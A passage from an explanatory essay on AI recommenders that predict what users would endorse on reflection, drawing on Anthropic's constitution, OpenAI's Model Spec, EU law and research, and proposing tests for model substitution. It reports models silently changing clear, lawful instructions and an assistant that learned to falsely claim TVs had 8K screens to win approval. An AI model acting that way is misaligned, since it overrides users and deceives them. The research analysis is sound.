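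Another provision accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Ana probably wouldn't endorse relying on an app for an hour of gossip every night. The two provisions are compatible if they govern different things. The app may give her what she asks for, but it shouldn't cultivate the habit by sending her notifications or queueing up the next clip.

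The constitution also warns against assuming too much about what users "really" want. This matters because "would endorse on reflection" is a prediction, and neither phrase specifies how the person reflects or how sure the model must be. Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules in most cases, on the grounds that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. It acknowledges that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. Ana couldn't work out from the constitution what would happen when she typed her request.

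The document covers Anthropic's general-access models and says companies building products on them may make reasonable product decisions without giving reasons. A video platform could therefore set its own policy on removed topics, and Claude would normally follow it.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach, in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This means more than obeying literal instructions, since models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.

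That could invite a model to override Ana, and the new text addresses this danger. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it can raise these points, for example with someone who might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision already made. The debate over idealised selves drew the same distinction between adviser and authority, and OpenAI has now written it into a model's instructions.

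One of the Spec's examples is nearly identical to Ana's case. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI counts placing the order straight away as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and also counts a flat refusal as a violation because it takes that request too far. The approved reply asks whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

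If Ana had said "don't let me binge on gossip", the example would apply directly, and the app should ask. But she said "no more gossip clips", which a model could reasonably read as an instruction about what to recommend. It could then skip the question and show her the clips she has now requested.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the revised Spec's memory rules mean that GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't save a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. Inferred preferences may never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. So the app can't override Ana's request for tonight's clips because it guesses she would disown them, or undo Sunday's removal because it guesses from her viewing that she loves gossip. Tonight's request also doesn't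 have to cancel the removal, so the app can show her gossip on Thursday and leave it out again on Friday.

The ranking doesn't help when both instructions are Ana's own explicit words, which is presumably why OpenAI needed the lava cake example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This one is better, but it ends after one question. If Ana answers "yes, an exception" five nights in a row, the question soon becomes a formality. The app might then ask whether she wants to keep the removal, drop it or have it enforced more firmly, which would at least return the decision to her now that the evidence has changed.

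OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives a reason for leaving such decisions with the user. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is about society, but it also applies to a company judging how a user should spend an evening.

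### Rules and what models do

Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission in the constitution.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured one kind of departure, in which a model weakens or changes instructions without telling the user. He gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. All the instructions were clear and lawful. Claude Opus 5.5 made such changes in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was among the higher of these, at 12.4%.

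A silent change conflicts with the constitution's example of the bug, in which Claude should state its disagreement and then do as the user wishes. The rates were highest in fields such as law and personnel, where a document can harm other people or expose a company to a lawsuit. A request for gossip raises no such worries, so these models might well leave it unchanged. But a silent change would be harder to notice in a feed than in a contract.

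AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes over four turns. In 75.4% of these cases, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. Models tend to agree with people who press them, so the admissions are weaker evidence of why the changes happened than the altered documents are of how often they happened. The admissions do suggest that a user who notices a change can often get the model to acknowledge it, though few people would think to question a feed.

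### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Most conflicts in a feed arise without Ana typing a request. She removes gossip on Sunday, then on Tuesday a friend sends her a gossip clip and she watches it to the end. Large platforms generally treat the earlier instruction as one consideration among several, as Facebook does with typed requests. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that TikTok tells users its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then starts learning from their behaviour again.

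Suppose a platform records Ana's removal as a penalty of 2 points, and reduces the penalty by a tenth each time she watches a gossip clip that someone sends her. In the earlier example, the gossip clip scored 2.56 and the woodworking clip 1.79. The removal lowers gossip to 0.56. After she has watched *k* clips, its score is:

$$
2.56 - 2\times 0.9^{k}
$$

At nine clips, gossip scores 1.785, just below woodworking. At ten, it scores 1.86 and returns to the top. Ana hasn't asked for this change, and the app doesn't notify her that her instruction no longer keeps gossip from ranking first.

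Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that this confuses training a profile with correcting it. In his example, someone reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The friend turns out to be well, but the reader's feed keeps showing articles about the illness. He proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one related article wouldn't end it early. The system can keep adjusting how it applies softer requests to "show less", as long as the platform makes clear what they mean.

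This is persuasive because Ana and Boris would finish the same ten clips, so finishing them is less informative about what Ana wants recommended than the removal she made deliberately to express it. Letting the clips erode that removal would cancel the better evidence.

One objection is that people forget their own settings. Someone who removed football after a bad season might wonder two years later why the app never shows it. Trattner proposes making the scope and duration of each request explicit, since showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different instructions. The app could also remind people of old removals from time to time, and leave them in place if it gets no reply.

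Under his rule, Tuesday's clip from a friend wouldn't restore gossip to Ana's recommendations, but Thursday's typed request could, because it is a deliberate act. The app would still have to find out whether she wants gossip back for good or only for that night. Trattner would also let people search for things they have removed from their recommendations, so Ana could find her clips on Thursday without changing Sunday's instruction.

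### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to change or influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must let users choose between them, and change their choice, directly and easily. If an LLM recommender gave substantial weight to a prediction of what users would endorse, that prediction would presumably count as a main parameter that the platform must disclose.

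Article 38 adds a duty for platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's preferences or behaviour. Choosing that option would free Ana from inferences based on her watch log, but it would also exclude inferences about what she would endorse. A feed ordered by general popularity might also contain plenty of celebrity gossip.

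Neither article obliges a platform to make Ana's removal last, and Trattner points out that neither creates a general right to a full reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms are meeting their duties to children. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults, and sees a chance to do so in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection proposal that the Commission is still preparing.

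## How could one test whether an endorsement is the user's or the model's?

A platform could meet its disclosure duties by telling users that its feed follows a prediction of what they would endorse on reflection. That statement would be accurate even if the prediction mostly reflected the language model's own opinion of how people should spend their time. Asking some users for their considered verdicts and counting how many the model predicted correctly may not reveal the problem. If few users disagree with the model, it can score well while overriding most of those who do.

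### How 85% accuracy can hide substitution

Suppose a platform tests a model on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each case pairs a user with a habit, such as Boris with his nightly gossip, and the model predicts whether the user endorses the habit on reflection. The platform also asks the model for its own verdict on the habit. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
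|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's verdict matches the model's own | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| User's verdict conflicts with the model's own | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

Because there are only two possible answers, whenever the model is wrong about a user who disagrees with it, it has predicted its own verdict. This happened in 55% of the conflicts. A program that always returned the model's own verdict would score 80%, so using information about the users added five points.

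Another model might be right in 680 of the 800 matching cases and 170 of the 200 conflicts. Its overall accuracy is also 85%, but it is equally accurate whether or not the user shares its opinion. Boris would be much better off with this model, but a platform that compared only overall accuracy would have no reason to choose it.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, made a similar comparison for surrogates, the people who decide on behalf of patients. They checked how many of the surrogates' wrong predictions of patients' wishes matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. These matches made up 62.5% of the 144 wrong predictions about resuscitation and 88.4% of the 294 about whether to extend life or relieve pain. The equivalent figure is 73% for the model in the table (110 of 150 errors) and 20% for the other model (30 of 150).

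Real data can hide the same problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" of people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 the same model scored with no information about anyone. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without personal information (0.175 apart on average) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 apart).

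A cautious predictor should stay near its starting point when the evidence is weak, so this closeness alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. But some of the twins' errors were systematic. The twins tended to give more socially desirable answers than their human counterparts, and they under-reported use of services like Netflix and TikTok. Both biases are worrying in a system that has to predict how Boris feels about celebrity gossip.

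### A design for the test

Researchers have already used most of the parts of a better test, though usually for other purposes. The combination below is a proposal.

1. **Record the model's own verdict.** Ask the model what it thinks of each habit, with no user data and in several wordings.
2. **Collect the user's verdict.** Let people reflect without the model's help, and record their answers before they see any prediction.
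3. **Ask for a prediction.** Give the model the user's history and statements, but not the verdict, and allow it to abstain.
4. **Compare the errors.** Report accuracy separately for users who agree with the model's own verdict and users who don't.
5. **Swap the model.** Repeat the predictions with other models and exactly the same evidence.
6. **Ask the user again later.** See which verdicts last.

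A random sample of users might contain only 20 conflicts, and an error rate of 55% would then have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 200 conflicts, the margin would be about 7 points. The testers should therefore look for people who endorse what models tend to disapprove of, as Boris does, and people who disown what models tend to approve of, such as someone who goes to the opera every month only to please a spouse.

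They should also include habits on which most people disagree with the model. When most people share the model's verdict, even an unbiased predictor that relied on majority opinion would miss many of the users who disagree. The earlier example of a survey in which 70% of gossip viewers endorsed the habit avoids this problem if the model disapproves of gossip. A predictor that follows the majority would then predict that Boris endorses his habit, while one that follows its own opinion would predict that he disowns it.

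### Changing the model, then changing the evidence

Suppose two models read the same notes on 200 gossip viewers, and one predicts that 35% of them endorse the habit while the other predicts 65%. The difference must come from the models, because both had the same information. But one model may be better at reading the notes, so the testers also need to check whether each model's errors lean towards its own recorded verdict on gossip. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model to hold opposite opinions of gossip, much as Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards different attitudes to risk, and see whether their predictions about Boris diverge.

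Existing models probably differ enough for swapping one for another to be informative. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that language models giving clinical advice vary both in their default values and in how much they respond to what a patient says they want. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found markedly different preferences among information sources in two models built from the same base model but given different later training. Agreement between models is less informative, since models trained on similar writing may all rate gossip low.

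Testers can also keep the same model and change one piece of evidence. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should check with the user before acting, uses pairs of cases that differ in one important feature. A simple keyword rule agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models tested did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 such pairs. The rule got many answers right without responding to the features that should have mattered.

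For endorsement, the pair could be two copies of Boris's notes, one containing "I'm glad I watch this" and the other "I wish I didn't". If the model makes the same prediction for both, his words haven't affected it. This test is particularly useful in the 800 cases where user and model agree, because a correct prediction there may not depend on anything the user said, as when a model cut gossip from everyone's feed and happened to please Ana.

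Even a correct prediction that responds to the user's words may rest on reasons the user would reject, and people seem to care about those reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people AI advisers that matched their measured values in different ways. Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended against the decision those values favoured. They chose it about ten percentage points more often than the adviser that recommended that decision for reasons they cared less about. A test of endorsement could therefore also vary the reasons in the notes. If Ana's only complaint is that gossip makes her late to bed, a model should respond differently once she says she now watches it at lunch.

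### Letting the model say it doesn't know

Carmen has never formed a view of her habit, so the form needs a "no verdict" option for users like her, as well as a "can't tell" option for the model. These should be separate because "no verdict" is a claim about Carmen that the testers can mark right or wrong, while "can't tell" only describes the evidence.

Testers can score the answers by giving 1 point for a correct prediction, subtracting 3 for a wrong one, and giving 0 for abstaining. Answering then gains points on average only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%. Before it could abstain, the model in the invented test had 90 right answers and 110 wrong ones in the conflicts, for a score of −240. If it now abstains in 80 of those cases, including 70 it would have got wrong, it has 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Its score rises to −40, and it overrides 20% of the users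 who disagree with it instead of 55%. Testers should also report how often the model abstains, because one that always abstains would override no one but would be useless.

Testers should also watch what the system does with a real feed. In *DelegationBench*, every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A recommender might answer "can't tell" about Carmen on a questionnaire and still drop the gossip clips from her feed.

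### Asking again

Some verdicts reflect only a passing mood, so testers could ask users again after a month. Suppose 40 of the 200 users who disagreed with the model have changed their minds by then. Excluding them hardly changes the result, since the model was wrong about 85 of the other 160, or 53%. If most of its errors had instead concerned people who later reached the verdict it predicted, the model would deserve some credit for predicting their later views.

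It would deserve that credit only if the recommender had not caused the change, so the platform would have to keep the predictions from affecting these users' feeds during the month between the two interviews.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test delayed questions. Eight people rated their chatbot conversations soon after having them, and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed in 40 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied. The statistical evidence is thin, since trust was the only one of five ratings to change significantly (p = 0.045). Most of the conversations were also about homework. But the workplace policy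 case is a good example of a verdict that improved because the person learned something.

Early approval can also be a harmful training target. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shopping assistants, using another model to simulate customers. When training rewarded immediate approval, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell. One assistant learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K screens. When the simulated customers saw the outcome of the purchase before rating the assistant, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

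Carmen can't find out whether her hour of gossip was worthwhile in the way a shopper eventually finds out what kind of screen the television has. A month's delay could still give her time to notice whether she sleeps better without the gossip.

### What current benchmarks measure

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they regard as supporting people's ability to shape their own futures. A language model wrote the 3,000 test messages, and another graded the replies. The most relevant behaviour is "Avoid Value Manipulation". In these tests, a simulated user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and faces a choice between that and a conventional benefit like money. The models scored 42.1% on average, so they often steered the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1% and Meta's 56.2%,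 though all the models are now old.

This is a real conflict between a user's values and what most people would advise. But the simulated user states the value outright, so the test can't show whether a model would infer it correctly. A chatbot that openly argues for the money also gives the user a chance to disagree, whereas a recommender can remove the palindromes without telling the user. The benchmark's "Ask Clarifying Questions" tests are relevant to abstention. The average score was only 24.2%, but four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%, which suggests that developers can train models to ask.

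Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, selected 152 varied value profiles from 959 Americans who had completed a questionnaire, and had models give each person advice on dilemmas drawn from a set of 1,501. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed various values. Without personalisation, the correlation between the values in the replies and the user's priorities was 0.13. The best method raised it to 0.52 by selecting the user's values most relevant to each dilemma and combining a prompt with extra training.

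The improvement was uneven, and the models were worst at matching people who put power, status and achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because those priorities conflict with the models' cautious, prosocial defaults. The result resembles the high error rate in the 200 invented conflicts. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately didn't have the people with these profiles judge the advice written for them, because users' opinions of a reply reflect its other qualities as well as its values. The study therefore measures how well the advice fits a questionnaire, and a person can value achievement highly and still wish they cared about it less.

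Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study also gives a reason not to let a language model grade the conflict cases. The model that judged the logic of the advice scored replies built around personal goals lower than those built around social ones (3.68 and 3.86 out of 5), even when only the prompt was changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge was probably penalising the values rather than the arguments. If a similar judge decided whether Boris's endorsement of gossip was "considered", the scoring would be affected by the bias the test is meant to detect.

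### Profiles that people like

Users can check a model's account of them directly if it is in words. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people make 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 make 20 choices between films. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences, such as how much they liked emotional depth, and could affirm or remove each one. Others could change a guess, for example from "like" to "love". The researchers compared models that used these corrections with models that had only the choices.

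Affirming and removing guesses made predictions of people's other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for moral dilemmas, but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). The film participants still clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. Liking a profile was therefore poor evidence that it predicted choices better.

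But predicting choices may be the wrong standard. The film question, "Which movie would you rather watch right now?", concerns a first-order desire. Someone who removes "loves action films" may be correcting a mistake, or may love action films and wish they didn't. In the second case, the edit makes the model better at representing what they endorse but worse at predicting what they watch. The experiment can't distinguish the two cases because nobody asked participants which tastes they wanted to have.

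Large platforms also treat approval as evidence. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of thousands of video platform users. A language model wrote a label for a group of videos each person had watched, and over 80% said the label summarised their history "very" or "extremely" closely. Ana and Boris could both say that about the label "celebrity news". Their approval would show that the label fitted the videos, but not how they felt about watching them.

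### Helping to build the model can make people trust it too much

Approval is even harder to interpret when users have helped to create the profile. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent their preferences about home energy. Each person filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of them. They then corrected the description in an interview, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description if the answers differed too much. Finally, the people and their agents separately answered questions about new situations.

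Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but when people and agents answered separately, their agreement ranged from nearly none to complete. The agents never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. The agents were most accurate on questions where people largely agreed with one another, so an agent could do well without using much of what it knew about its owner. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed about slowing down electric car charging at times of low renewable power, the agent supported the idea and the person opposed it, a pattern no participant could have noticed from their own agent alone.

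Some people moved towards the agent's answer. One participant liked the idea of time-of-day energy discounts, partly because they might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer focused on how hard it would be for struggling households to change their routines. The participant then said the answer had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Fell suggests several reasons for such overtrust, including that people readily see vague descriptions as personal and are fond of things they helped to make.

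The study had 12 participants and one researcher coding the interviews, so it can't show how common overtrust is, but it illustrates why users have to give their verdict before they see the model's prediction. Suppose that, in the invented test, 60 of the 110 people whom the model overrode decided it was right after reading its prediction. Errors would fall from 150 to 90, and accuracy would rise from 85% to 91%, without any change in the predictions.

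Some such changes seem to reflect better self-understanding. One of Fell's participants, for example, opposed automatic control of appliances, then realised from the agent's answer that he objected to control by somebody else. Testers could record people's verdicts before and after they see the prediction, then ask again later without showing it. A change that lasts, and that the person can explain in their own terms, deserves more weight than immediate agreement.

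### If no reflection is neutral

All these comparisons treat the user's considered verdict as the standard, but that verdict depends on who asks, when, and with what information. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing how to elicit reflective endorsement involves substantive value judgements. Fell says the final survey in his own study couldn't provide a stable "ground truth" because people's views on unfamiliar subjects change with context. If every reflection is influenced by somebody, it may seem arbitrary to call one answer the user's and another the model's.

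The test needs a reflection that is independent of the model being tested, even if it isn't neutral. If Ana talks gossip over with her sister, her sister will influence her, but we have no reason to expect that influence to match a particular language model's opinions. Suppose some users reflect with relatives, some alone and some with a printed list of questions. If the model's errors still lean towards its own verdict, the choice of procedure is unlikely to be the reason.

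Some of the comparisons can reveal a model's influence even if nobody knows what Boris would ultimately endorse. If the prediction about Boris changes when the platform switches models but keeps the evidence fixed, at least one of the predictions depends on something other than Boris. The same is true if a prediction doesn't change when he goes from saying "I'm glad" to saying "I wish I didn't". These tests are less useful for deciding which model is right.

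The studies of medical surrogates also relied on an imperfect standard. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers can't find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so most use patients' answers about hypothetical situations instead. Those answers were still good enough for Fagerlin and colleagues to detect projection.

The objection is strongest for people like Carmen. If she approves of her habit under half the procedures and disapproves under the other half, she gives no single verdict for the model to predict. Testers can still mark down a model that confidently predicts she would disown the habit, because that confidence didn't come from her answers. But if she gives a firm answer for the first time during the test, the questions may have helped to create it, and asking her again a month later would show only whether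 it had lasted.

A good result would also leave open whether a verdict is the user's own in the deeper sense that concerns philosophers of autonomy. If every model, including models that tend to praise romance novels, predicts from Dina's notes that she disowns her taste for them, the platform can be fairly sure that the verdict didn't come from a model, but she may still have absorbed it from her old teacher.
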